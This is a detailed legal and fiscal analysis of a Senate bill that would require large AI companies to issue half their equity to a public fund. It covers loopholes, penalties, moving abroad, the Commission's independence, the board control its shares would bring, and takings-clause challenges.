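Copying existing stock is simpler, and it gives the government allies, since private investors with the same shares also want the company to pay dividends and keep its value. Bearer-Friend and Polcz saw two drawbacks: the government would own part of businesses unrelated to AI, and its control rights would vary from company to company. The bill prevents the first by requiring structural separation. The second seems a smaller problem than they suggest, because half of every class always carries half of the votes.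 Control would still vary somewhat where investors have contractual powers, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale, because the Fund would receive copies of shares, not of contract rights.

The drafters made a reasonable choice for listed companies, whose stock is simple and has a market price. For start-ups with several layers of preferred stock, a special security might have been fairer to employees.

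### Before the shares are due

The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Existing companies would have the same 90 days to split off their other businesses. A company that grew past the threshold later would owe the tax within 90 days of qualifying, according to the U.S. Senate summary. The bill doesn't set a date for filing the tax return or delivering the shares, so the Treasury would have to choose one.

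Ninety days is long enough for owners to take money out. If the $10 billion company spent $2 billion buying back 20 million of its shares, the old owners would have the cash and the Fund would get half of what was left, $4 billion instead of $5 billion. To prevent this, the bill ignores buybacks when counting the shares on which a company owes tax. The company would still have to issue 100 million shares although only 80 million were outstanding, which would give the Fund 55.6 percent. That contradicts the bill's basic rule that the Treasury should hold 50 percent once the company has paid. The bill also sets no starting date for counting buybacks, so read literally, it would count every share a company had ever bought back.

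The bill has no similar rule for dividends. The company could pay its owners the same $2 billion as a special dividend before the tax took effect, and the Fund would again receive half of an $8 billion company.

Buybacks after the tax could give the government a majority, because the matching rule only prevents its stake from being diluted. American Action Forum writes that the stake would be "permanently fixed at 50 percent", but if a company with 200 million shares bought back 20 million from private owners and the Fund sold none, the stake would rise to 55.6 percent. To avoid this, managers would have to stop buying back stock or persuade the Fund to sell shares in proportion to its stake.

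Shareholders could not stop the initial issue by voting against it. A company's charter normally limits the number of shares it may issue, and shareholders must vote to raise that limit. The bill overrides such limits and any approval required by the company's governing documents. The bill is less clear about the promises that start-ups make to their investors. Preferred stock often entitles its holders to extra shares if the company later issues stock at a lower price, and the Fund would pay nothing for its shares. If that protection applied, the company would owe more shares to those investors and then an equal number to the Fund, further diluting founders and employees.

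### Reports and penalties

To find companies that fail to declare themselves, the IRS would rely partly on reports from large buyers of AI products, who would have to state how much they spent and name the sellers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that taxpayers comply better when a third party reports on them than when they report on themselves.

The reporting threshold for 2026 is $32 million, higher than the $25 million in the sponsors' summary, because the bill uses a tax code figure that the IRS adjusts for inflation. The threshold applies to a buyer's total AI purchases, so a hospital group that spent $20 million with one supplier and $15 million with another would have to name both.

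These reports would be most useful for finding little-known suppliers, such as a maker of server parts that sells to a few cloud companies. They would reveal little about companies that sell subscriptions to the public, because individuals don't have to report, but those companies are usually easy to find. Buyers might also have trouble knowing what to report. An AI service counts only if it uses a model whose training passed the bill's computing threshold, and developers often keep secret how much computing they used.

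A buyer who failed to report would face the same penalties that apply to other missing information returns. For returns due in 2027, the IRS lists a basic penalty of $340. If the failure was deliberate, the penalty would be at least 10 percent of the amount the buyer should have reported, which is at least $5 million for $50 million of purchases.

The AI company would owe an extra $1 million if it did not file its own tax return. A company that filed on time but withheld the shares would not owe this penalty, although Leddy describes it as a penalty for failing to remit the tax. The $1 million replaces the usual late-filing penalty, which grows by 5 percent of the unpaid tax each month, up to 25 percent. For a company that owed $5 billion of stock, the usual penalty could reach $1.25 billion.

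The penalty for underpaying is much harsher, and the company would have to pay it in shares. The bill would increase the tax by the number of shares that a 60 percent rate would require, minus "the amount of tax remitted". For a company with 100 million shares, a 60 percent rate would require 150 million new shares. If the company had remitted nothing, it would owe all 150 million on top of the original 100 million. The Fund would then hold 250 million of the company's 350 million shares, or 71.4 percent.

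The drafters may have meant a milder penalty, since the choice of 60 percent suggests they wanted a company that underpaid to end up with a 60 percent public stake. Getting that result requires subtracting the 100 million shares the company should have remitted, which leaves an addition of 50 million. The result is the same if the company delivers the 100 million late and the IRS calculates the penalty afterwards. The plain wording points to 71.4 percent, but courts tend to read unclear tax penalties in the taxpayer's favor, so 60 percent is the more likely outcome.

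On either reading, a company that miscounted and delivered one share too few would owe about 50 million more shares, giving the government a clear majority of the votes instead of half. The ordinary penalty for an inaccurate return is 20 percent of the shortfall, which here would be a fifth of one share. Existing law excuses taxpayers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. That defense would probably apply here, because the bill puts its penalty in the same section of the tax code as the ordinary one.

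Another existing rule gives companies an incentive not to file a return. The tax code imposes accuracy penalties only on taxpayers who filed one, and the bill doesn't change that. A company that filed nothing would seem to owe its 100 million shares plus $1 million, while one that filed and fell short could lose control. Deliberately not filing is a crime, so few executives would try it, but the drafters should have made the penalty for not filing at least as severe.

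### Moving abroad

Magness told The Center Square that technology companies are highly mobile and that the tax "could trigger offshoring". R Street predicts that the tax would "hand China the lead" in AI. Neither estimates how many companies would leave.

American law already limits inversions, in which a US company leaves the country by arranging for a foreign company to acquire it while its old owners keep most of the combined business. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, the tax treatment depends on how much of the foreign parent the old owners hold. The bill would set a much stricter test for covered companies.

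| Old owners' share of the foreign parent | Status under current law | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | American | American |
| 60% to just under 80% | Foreign, with extra tax on some gains for ten years | American |
| More than 50% but under 60% | Foreign | American |
| 50% or less | Foreign | American if managers run it mainly from the US and it has significant business there |

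"Significant" business means that at least a quarter of the group's employees, pay, assets or income is in the United States. Any one of the four is enough.

Both current law and the bill make an exception for a group with substantial business in the foreign parent's home country. Under the Treasury rules that the bill adopts, at least 25% of the group's employees, 25% of its assets and 25% of its income must be there. A company with its data centers in Texas and most of its staff in California could not qualify by opening an office in Dublin. A company that merged with a large foreign one might qualify, but its American business would usually remain a US subsidiary and still owe the tax.

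A company would gain little by moving abroad after handing over the shares. It would not get them back, and the Fund could use its half of the votes to block a merger with a foreign company. Shifting profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, a common way to reduce income tax, wouldn't help either, because the Fund would own half of the parent and therefore half of the parent's interest in the subsidiary. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention this global reach as an advantage of taxing equity.

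To avoid the tax, a company would have to leave the United States before it took effect. The new inversion rule would start on the same day as the tax, and the bill doesn't specify whether the rule covers moves completed earlier. The current 80 percent rule would still apply to a company that changed its address but kept the same owners and business. Transferring the technology itself abroad could also trigger a large income tax. Magness's warning is therefore mostly unconvincing for established companies.

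The argument that companies could escape the tax by registering abroad is much more convincing for companies that don't exist yet. The U.S. Code and the bill both define an inversion as the acquisition of an American business, so neither rule applies to a company that was foreign from the start. The US generally treats a corporation as domestic if it was formed under American law, wherever its managers work. Two engineers in San Francisco could register their start-up in Ireland or Singapore and still hire the same people and rent the same computers. Their company would escape the tax unless courts read the bill literally enough to cover foreign companies.

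Early investors would have good reason to insist on foreign registration. A 10 percent stake in a start-up that grew to $4 billion in value would be worth $400 million if the company was outside the tax and $200 million if it was inside. American investors and lawyers prefer companies formed in Delaware, but the drawbacks of registering abroad are small compared with that $200 million difference.

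Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that an equity tax would reduce investment in AI and might slow its development, but they consider this acceptable in order to address AI's harms. That argument doesn't help if the same development continues at companies the tax doesn't cover. Congress could close much of this gap by also taxing foreign AI companies whose managers work mainly in the United States. The bill already includes a test of where managers work, but applies it only to companies that have acquired an American company.

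## Who would control the government's shares?

For Sanders, the votes and board seats that would come with the shares matter more than the money. When NPR asked him how much a $1,000 check would help people, he replied that having 50 percent representation at every major AI company was "the more important point".

### The seven commissioners

The Commission would be part of the Treasury Department. The president would choose each of its seven members from a congressional leader's list. The U.S. Senate text assigns the seats as follows.

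| Seat | Who submits the list | Committee leaders consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader | None |
| Vice chair | Speaker of the House | None |
| Labor representative | Senate majority leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Expert in managing public or institutional funds | Speaker of the House | House Ways and Means |
| AI expert | Senate majority leader | Senate Commerce |
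| Privacy expert | Speaker of the House | House Judiciary |
| Public safety or national security representative | Senate majority leader | Senate Armed Services |

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes this as choosing from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". But the minority party would not submit any of the lists, and its senior members on five committees would only have a right to be consulted. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but the majority could fill the other three seats with independents who agree with it.

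The bill doesn't set a minimum number of names, so a leader could submit a list of one. Presidents of both parties have argued that Congress can only recommend candidates, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate. A president who disliked the lists might ignore them. The bill also sets no deadline for submitting a list, so a Senate majority leader who opposed the law could leave four of the seven seats empty, including the chair, by not submitting lists.

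Commissioners would serve five-year terms. The bill doesn't stagger the terms, and anyone who filled a vacancy would serve only the rest of the previous member's term. All seven terms would therefore end at about the same time, and the president then in office could appoint an entirely new Commission.

The ethics rules would bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependents from owning any stake in a covered company. Commissioners would have to put their other stocks in a blind trust. Anyone who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years would be ineligible to serve. During their first two years, commissioners would have to stay out of decisions that uniquely affected anyone who had formerly employed them, their spouse or their dependents. After leaving, they could not work for a covered company or join its board for five years.

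These rules would make the AI seat hard to fill, since so much of the industry counts as a covered company. Hiring staff might be even harder, because the bill caps their pay at a federal rate below $200,000 a year, far less than private firms pay people to manage much smaller funds.

### Could the president fire them?

The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 1914. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

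President Trump had fired the FTC's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of those failings. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The justices held 6–3 that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and that the president must be free to fire the officials who exercise it. They overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection.

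The ruling covers the Sanders Commission only if voting the government's shares counts as executive power. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the FTC's powers to write binding rules, judge cases against companies and sue on the government's behalf. The Commission would have none of these powers, because the Treasury would collect the tax and the FTC would enforce the separation of AI businesses. Roberts also wrote that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power, and a fired commissioner could argue that the Commission is one of them because it only manages an investment.

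That argument would probably fail. The Commission would belong to a cabinet department and use federal property to pursue goals set by Congress. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and that description fits outvoting a company's private owners to promote worker welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of commissions that wield executive power from being removed without cause.

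Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the Commission as "modeled on the Federal Reserve to shield the fund from political pressure". The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, when the justices voted five to four to leave Governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority emphasized the central bank's unique historical status and role, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), but a new AI commission would have no such history.

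The sponsors' best precedent might be the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Roberts named as forerunners of the Federal Reserve. The federal government owned a fifth of each bank's stock and private investors owned the rest, so the government has held stakes in private companies since soon after the country's founding. But Roberts mentioned the banks because they influenced monetary policy, which the Commission would not do.

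The Commission also resembles the Federal Reserve less than the professors suggest. Both have seven seats at the top and cover their costs without an annual appropriation. But Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, are not part of a cabinet department and are not chosen from lists written by party leaders.

If judges struck down the removal clause, the rest of the law would probably survive. Roberts noted that the Court usually removes only the invalid clause. The Commission would still control half the votes at every covered company, but the president could fire its members at will. Justice Gorsuch asked in a separate opinion whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them, a question senators can consider before they vote on S. 4825.

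The FTC also shows that a party limit does little. The law allows one party no more than three of the FTC's five seats, yet the firings left only Republicans. A president could do the same to the bill's commission, firing three members from the other party and continuing with the remaining four, since a quorum is usually a majority of members when a law doesn't set one. Trump could do this if the bill became law before January 2029. Sanders told NPR that he doubts Trump would be an ally, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the president's private deals with AI companies a form of corruption.

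Congress could reduce this risk without protecting anyone's job. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. If the Commission needed five votes to act, four members of one party could not use the shares on their own. But a divided or half-empty Commission might not vote the shares at all.

### What half the votes can do

With half the votes, the Fund could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but not pass one alone.

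Suppose a company has 400 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 60 million special shares with ten votes each. The founder then has 600 million of the company's 1 billion votes and wins every ballot alone. The Fund would receive the same number of shares in each class, which would give it another 1 billion votes.

| Owner | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 60% | 30% |
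| Other private investors | 40% | 20% |
| The Fund | None | 50% |

The founder could no longer pass anything without the Fund, even with every other investor's support. The Fund could win a vote with either the founder or a single small investor.

The Fund's share of the votes could also rise without any action by the Fund, and the bill doesn't prevent this. Founders' special shares usually turn into ordinary ones when the founder sells them. If this founder sold half of theirs, the sold shares would carry 30 million votes instead of 300 million, and the Fund would have 58 percent of the total.

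In practice, half the votes would often give the Fund a majority of those cast, because many small investors don't vote. If private owners cast 80 percent of their votes, the Fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about 56 percent.

The Fund's absence could also prevent a company from holding a valid shareholder meeting. Delaware's default rule requires the holders of a majority of the votes to take part, although companies may set a lower requirement. The private owners would have exactly half the votes, which is not a majority. This problem could arise soon after the bill became law, because the tax would take effect in 90 days and the Senate might take longer than that to confirm any commissioners.

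### Half the board, or all of it?

Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't normally vote on whether to release an AI model. To stop a release, the public would need directors on the company's board. In his newspaper article, Sanders promised "equal representation" on the board. The bill goes further by ordering the Commission to elect as many directors as the Fund's shares allow.

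In a contested election at most large US companies, shareholders can vote all their shares for each open seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. A Fund with 56 percent of the votes cast could therefore fill the whole board, and the bill appears to require it to do so. This would take more than one annual meeting at companies whose directors serve staggered terms. If the sponsors wanted the Fund to fill only half the seats, the bill should have specified that.

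Directors with half the seats could stop the board from approving a new data center, because a tied motion fails. They could not order the company to withdraw a product it already sells, and executives make many decisions without asking the board. Directors with a majority could withdraw the product and replace the chief executive.

The Commission would also have to find many directors, because the Clayton Act generally keeps it from putting the same person on competing boards. If the tax covered 200 companies with ten directors each, filling half the seats would take about 1,000 appointments.

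The bill requires only that these directors be "qualified individuals". Its ban on owning AI stocks and its five-year wait before working for an AI company apply to commissioners, not to the directors they choose. Other federal ethics laws might cover the directors if they count as government employees, which the bill leaves unclear. The omission is serious because the directors would see and vote on a company's plans.

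### Five goals

The Commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among covered companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would have to consult the Secretary of Labor, whom the president can fire, about how to manage the Fund.

The list doesn't include profit. "Financial solvency" presumably means that a company can pay its debts, which is a much lower standard than earning a good return. The bill also doesn't rank the goals. Suppose a company plans a data center that would employ 2,000 people and run on gas turbines. Commissioners could defend a vote for it on grounds of worker welfare or a vote against it on grounds of sustainability.

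The Fund's directors would have to pursue the same goals. Ordinary company law requires directors to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue a director who sacrifices those interests for an outsider. The bill would override that duty for the Fund's directors, even when a decision cost the company money. Nobody could sue them for advancing one of the goals, or challenge a decision of the full board because it did so.

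American Action Forum writes that this immunity would also cover private directors who vote with the government. The bill names only the Fund's directors, but protecting the board's decision would have much the same effect. A shareholder could still sue a director for taking a bribe or selling secrets, but the goals are so broad that a director could connect almost any honest business decision to at least one of them.

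The main check on the Commission would be public disclosure. At least every three months, the Commission would have to publish every shareholder vote it had cast, in a machine-readable format. American mutual funds have to report their votes less often. The public would see much less of board meetings, where more of the important decisions happen. The Commission would report on board activity once a year, leaving out confidential company information.

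The rule on that yearly report also contains a mistake. It covers the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of a covered company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so the rule as written applies to no one. The drafters probably meant the directors the Commission appoints.

### The case for a public voice

Sanders fears that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and escape human control. He told the Associated Press that the public needs "a significant seat at the table". He described the bill as the best his side could do "at the moment".

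The dangers Sanders describes are a good argument for some kind of public control. It is harder to justify exercising that control through shares, since Congress can already ban or license a product without owning the company that makes it. One argument for shares is that Congress hasn't done so. In his NPR interview, Sanders blamed the industry's election spending for the lack of any significant AI law. Directors could object to a particular product without waiting for Congress.

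But the same spending could influence the president and the senators who choose the commissioners. The industry would also have one more reason to spend, since those seven commissioners would control half the votes at every large AI company.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue to the companies that a permanent public stake under a published law would be more predictable than orders from the executive branch, which they write forced Anthropic to abruptly take its Fable model offline. Their example also shows that the government doesn't need shares to stop a model. The bill would not repeal whatever powers the government used, so companies would be subject to both the Commission and such orders.

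### Would the government start protecting profits?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share Bernie Sanders' aims, but in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* they argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to weaken regulation and tolerate the exploitation of workers. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the Fund's stake would double too, so they expect its managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

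Their first example is Norway's wealth fund. It owns shares in oil companies, but they write that it has not made those companies greener and that dependence on oil money has held back the government's own climate policy. Their second example is American public pension funds, whose legal duty to earn money for their members outweighs any wish to use their shares for the public good.

The essay appeared six days before the bill's text, which addresses the pension example well. The Commission and its directors would not have a duty to maximize returns, and the bill protects directors who choose safety over profit. The Norwegian example is weaker than it looks because that fund usually owns only a percent or two of a company and could never have forced an oil producer to change course.

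The bill doesn't address the broader problem that Congress and the president would also come to depend on the money. The Commission's goals don't bind senators, and because yearly spending would depend on the Fund's market value, a senator voting on a strict safety law would know that it might reduce the next year's checks.

Taxes create a milder version of the same problem. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits. A tax on data centers' energy use, which the essay mentions as an alternative, would raise more money as data centers used more power. But neither tax would tie so much public spending to one industry's stock prices.

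### One owner across an industry

American Action Forum's *AI*, published before the bill's text, warns that government shareholding could weaken competition. Even if a different person represented the government at each rival company, they would all work for the same owner, which might prefer to manage the industry as a whole. The think tank also expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, and it expects customers to choose AI tools by asking "who do you know at the White House?"

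American Action Forum's later analysis overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. Index funds legally own shares in most of the large technology companies at once, and the Clayton Act provision the analysis cites restricts shared directors and officers. The concern is still reasonable, because a government that owned half of two rivals would have much more influence over them than an index fund with 8 percent of each.

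The bill would bar the Commission from using its rights at competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct or "has the effect" of doing so. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every government director has the same goals. The bill names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Antitrust law might not help either, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, is not subject to it.

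The ban could also defeat one of the bill's main purposes. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but a court that took the ban literally might forbid the Commission from slowing down more than one competitor at a time. Suppose the Commission voted at both Anthropic and OpenAI to delay new models by three months for more safety testing. Because the two companies compete partly on release dates, the votes would in effect coordinate their competition. If the Commission acted at only one company, the other would gain three months. The bill needs an exception for published safety standards that apply to every company.

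Start-ups would have less protection. The government would own half of each established company but nothing in a start-up with less than $200 million in AI receipts, so a costly licensing rule that kept start-ups out could increase the Fund's value. The Commission's competition goal would not help start-ups, because it covers only fair competition "among applicable AI companies". The bill avoids favoritism between large companies by taking half of each one, so the think tank's complaint about the government picking winners applies better to Trump's individual deals than to the bill.

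### Political control

The federal government regulates AI companies, buys their products, and can sue or prosecute them. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute before the bill's text appeared, DeHaven (2026) compares a government that also owns shares in these companies to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. He warns that once one party accepts government ownership, the other will use it for its own ends.

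Sanders would not deny that he wants political control, which he considers the democratic part of the plan. His allies reply that the Commission is bipartisan and independent, with public votes and strict ethics rules, and that Trump's private deals have none of these safeguards. The public votes and ethics rules are advantages whether or not the president can fire commissioners.

The Commission's independence is much weaker. The bill does not stop it from sharing what its directors learn with the agencies that regulate AI companies or buy from them. After *Slaughter*, the president can fire the heads of the FTC at will and could probably fire the Commission's members too. The president would then control both a regulator of the AI companies and half of each company's shares.

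A president could use the Commission against Sanders' aims. The public safety seat may go to a national security representative, who might argue that the country is safer if American companies release powerful models before Chinese companies do. The Fund's directors could vote to skip a round of testing for that reason, and the immunity that Sanders wrote for cautious directors would also protect them.

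## Could the transfer survive a constitutional challenge?

The Congressional Research Service report predicts a lawsuit without giving its legal grounds, but law professors and past Supreme Court decisions supply several. A company could argue that the government had taken private property without paying for it, that Congress had failed to divide a direct tax among the states by population, or that a tax bill may not begin in the Senate.

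The takings argument is the strongest and would probably defeat the bill as drafted. The direct-tax argument depends on a question the Supreme Court expressly left open in 2024. The argument about the Senate has some merit, but Congress could easily avoid it.

### Tax or taking?

Ordinary taxes don't violate the Fifth Amendment's rule against taking private property without just compensation. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District*, a 2013 case about building permits, the Supreme Court said it is beyond dispute that taxes are not takings. But the Court declined to say when a charge that a government calls a tax becomes so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation.

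Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks the Sanders plan is an unconstitutional taking. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a response in The Volokh Conspiracy to Sanders' newspaper article, he writes that stock is private property and that seizing half of a business is as much a taking as seizing half of a house. He argues that calling the seizure a tax doesn't change this, because otherwise Congress could take over anyone's home by imposing a tax payable in land-use rights. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking even though the landlord had lost only a small part of a roof to a cable company's box. He adds that control is a key part of ownership and that Sanders openly wants control.

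Somin is right that calling the transfer a tax doesn't settle whether it is one. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the health insurance mandate as a tax even though Congress had called the payment a penalty. Judges could use the same approach to decide that something Congress calls a tax is really a seizure.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in their law article that issuing new shares dilutes the existing ones without confiscating them. Nobody owns the new shares until the company creates them. Dilution may lower the value of existing shares, but courts rarely treat a fall in value as a taking. In 1993 the Supreme Court wrote that even a serious loss of value is not enough by itself to prove a taking.

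The dilution argument is clever, but it is hard to reconcile with *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organizers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The growers kept all their land, and the right of entry had not existed until the state created it. The Supreme Court still found a taking, because the state had created that right by taking away part of the growers' right to keep people off their land. Issuing new shares to the Fund would similarly reduce the existing owners' portion of the votes and profits. The government could reply that a right of entry burdens a particular piece of land, while a share burdens no particular asset. The Supreme Court has apparently never ruled on a law that forced a healthy company to issue stock without payment.

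The professors also quote a summary of the case law from *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, by Ari Glogower, a law professor at Northwestern University. A tax typically falls on a broad group that shares some characteristic, while a taking falls on one owner. A taking usually concerns a particular piece of property and often serves a designated purpose instead of the general welfare.

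By these standards, the bill looks partly like a tax, because it covers every company above a revenue threshold, and partly like a taking, because it demands one particular kind of property. The Fund's money could go to almost anything from housing to a "habitable environment", which is a very general welfare purpose, but its votes have the narrower purpose of changing how AI companies behave.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that governments have long accepted taxes in kind. Federal, state and local authorities take real estate and other property to settle tax debts, and a Massachusetts program lets residents over 60 work off part of their property tax. In most of these examples, the taxpayer owes a sum of money and settles it with something else, whereas under the Senate text of the bill, a company never owes a sum of money and may not pay in cash.

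### Oyster shells and raisins

The professors' best precedent for a compulsory tax in kind is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and experts had advised the state to put empty shells back on them for young oysters to grow on. A 1927 law required each oyster packer to pay a $25 license fee and hand over 10 percent of the season's shells, or their cash value if the state preferred. A firm that had packed 50,000 bushels in 1926 refused, arguing that this would take its property without compensation.

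The justices ruled for Maryland. They reasoned that the state could have charged a cash tax equal to 10 percent of the shells' value, so it could ask for shells instead. The result for the packer was "not materially different", because a packer wanted empty shells only for the money they would bring.

That reasoning covers the value of a shareholder's stake but not the control that comes with it. Maryland's packers gave up some shells but kept full control of their packing houses. Suppose Congress taxed a $10 billion company $5 billion. If the company paid in cash, its owners would have all of a company worth $5 billion. If it paid in new shares, they would have half of a company worth $10 billion. They would be $5 billion poorer either way. But a founder with 51 percent of the votes would still run the company after a cash payment. After a payment in shares, the founder would have 25.5 percent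 of the votes and the government 50 percent.

*Leonard* also rests on the premise that the government could lawfully have demanded the same amount in money. The packers conceded that point, but AI companies would not concede it, because a federal tax of half a company's value might be an unapportioned direct tax.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is worse for the bill. Under a program dating from 1949, the government could make the raisin industry set aside part of its crop to keep prices up. The set-aside was 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in another, according to PastPaperHero's case summary, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture, 576 U.S. 350 (2015)*. Growers received whatever the government earned from these raisins after expenses, which in some years was nothing. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to take part, sold all their raisins, and fought the resulting fines up to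 the Supreme Court.

Eight of the nine justices agreed that the program took the growers' property. Justice Sotomayor dissented and would have treated the program as a regulation of their property, according to Legal Planet's *Breaking News* (2015). The government usually fares better under that approach because judges weigh the owner's loss against other factors.

The majority rejected several arguments that the bill's supporters might want to use. SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* summarizes the holding that the Fifth Amendment protects movable goods just as it protects land. The growers' remaining interest in the proceeds did not excuse the taking, so letting shareholders keep half of their company probably would not either. The government also could not defend the program by saying that growers chose to be in the raisin business. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) notes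 that government lawyers had suggested growing other crops or selling the grapes for wine. An AI company could likewise leave the AI business or keep its sales under $200 million, but *Horne* suggests this choice wouldn't save the bill.

Chief Justice Roberts also distinguished *Leonard*, because raisins are private property. "Raisins are not like oysters", he wrote, according to The New York Times. Another post on The Volokh Conspiracy explains that oysters are wild animals, and a state can claim to own them until it lets somebody take them. On this reading, Maryland's packers were giving back a little of what had belonged to the state.

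The 1929 opinion rests on the equivalence of shells and money, not on public ownership of the oysters, and it mentions that some of them came from Virginia and New Jersey, where Maryland owned nothing. But lower courts have to follow the newer decision. If *Leonard* is now a case about public property, it helps the bill only if AI is public property too.

The bill's findings seem written to support this argument, but they probably wouldn't persuade a judge. They declare AI a "public resource" and state that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work behind it. Maryland law had treated wild oysters as state property long before anyone packed them, but no American law has ever given the government ownership of human knowledge. The Supreme Court also held in *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith* (1980) that a legislature cannot turn private property into public property just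 by declaring it public.

| | Maryland's oyster shells | The raisin program | The Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What owners give up | 10% of empty shells | 47% and 30% of two years' crops | Half of a company's equity |
| Legal form | License tax | Market regulation | Excise tax |
| Could the government accept money instead? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect on control of the business | None | None | Government gets half the votes |
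| Supreme Court | Valid | Taking | Undecided |

The sponsors' best answer to *Horne* is that the raisin program was never a tax. The Agriculture Department ran it to support prices, so the justices did not need to decide what Congress may collect under its taxing power. *Horne* may also matter less than it appears to. Echeverria and Blumm (2016), in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, call the Court's analysis "confused and confusing" and doubt that anyone can yet say how far it reaches. Echeverria had filed briefs on the government's side, but the criticism is fair, because a broad reading of *Horne* would forbid almost any tax in goods, however small.

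### The problem of fungibility

Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that fungibility is the "most substantial hurdle" for a tax in kind. Property is fungible if any unit is as good as any other, as with dollars or barrels of the same oil. This hurdle comes from *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, which the U.S. Supreme Court (1998) decided without a majority opinion.

Eastern had left the coal industry in 1965, but a 1992 law made it pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before 1966. Four justices called this a taking. Justice Kennedy agreed that the law was unconstitutional, but because it was unfairly retroactive. He did not think it was a taking, because Eastern merely owed money and could raise it however it liked. The four dissenters also thought it was not a taking, so five justices took the view that the Takings Clause does not apply to general duties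 to pay. Justice Breyer asked why, if an order to pay somebody else could be a taking, an order to pay the government would not be one too, "i.e., when it assesses a tax".

Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the legal scholar Eric Kades, who concludes from the case that a demand for money or something equally fungible is a tax, while a demand for a specific, non-fungible asset is a taking. They argue that a demand for publicly traded shares could count as a tax, since the financial world generally treats such shares as equivalent to cash. They acknowledge that no court has tested this.

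The government lost *Horne* even though raisins of a given grade are interchangeable and have a market price, so fungibility can't settle the question by itself. In *Eastern*, Kennedy and the dissenters cared that the company could choose how to pay, a choice the bill doesn't give. By that standard, even a transfer of Nvidia shares fails, though they are among the easiest assets in the world to sell.

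Bearer-Friend and Polcz recognize part of this problem in a footnote, where they separate three questions: whether a tax must fall on cash, whether the taxpayer must pay it in cash, and whether the government must state the amount owed in cash. They regard the first two as settled in favor of taxes in kind and call the third the largest constitutional question. That third question would be hard for the bill, which states the amount owed in shares.

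*Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023) shows why it matters whether a debt is set in dollars or in shares. A Minnesota county sold a woman's condominium for $40,000 to collect $15,000 in taxes and charges, and kept the rest. The Supreme Court held that the county could take property to cover what she owed but not more. A judge can apply that limit only if there is a sum to compare the property with. The bill provides no such sum because it defines what a company owes as half its shares.

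Congress could fix much of this by imposing a $5 billion tax on the $10 billion company and letting it pay in cash or new stock. At the $50 a share that investors would pay after the dilution, $5 billion equals the 100 million shares the bill requires. But rich companies would pay in cash to keep the government from gaining votes, and only those short of money would pay in stock, so Sanders would get his revenue but lose most of the control he wants. Maryland's law let the state choose the form of payment. Copying that would preserve the votes, but the company would still have no say in how it paid.

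### Shares that nobody can price

Stock in an unlisted company is much less like cash. Ordinary shares in the same start-up are interchangeable, but the owner often can't sell them without the company's permission, and there may be no buyer or current price. Preferred shares may also give different rights to each round of investors.

Unlike cash, shares can be hard to value, and the bill provides for this. If shares have no readily available market price, the Treasury must value them at least once a year, using the latest transaction, an appraisal or some other reasonable method. Partnership interests, which the bill also covers, are even harder to sell because partners usually have to approve a new member.

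This would affect large companies as well as start-ups. Amazon and Google would have to separate their AI businesses and pay the tax in the new companies' stock. If they gave those shares to their shareholders and listed them quickly, a market price might emerge before the tax was due. Otherwise, some of the biggest payments to the Fund would consist of stock that had never traded. The sponsors therefore have an arguable case on fungibility for listed shares, but unlisted shares would probably fail even the generous test that Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose.

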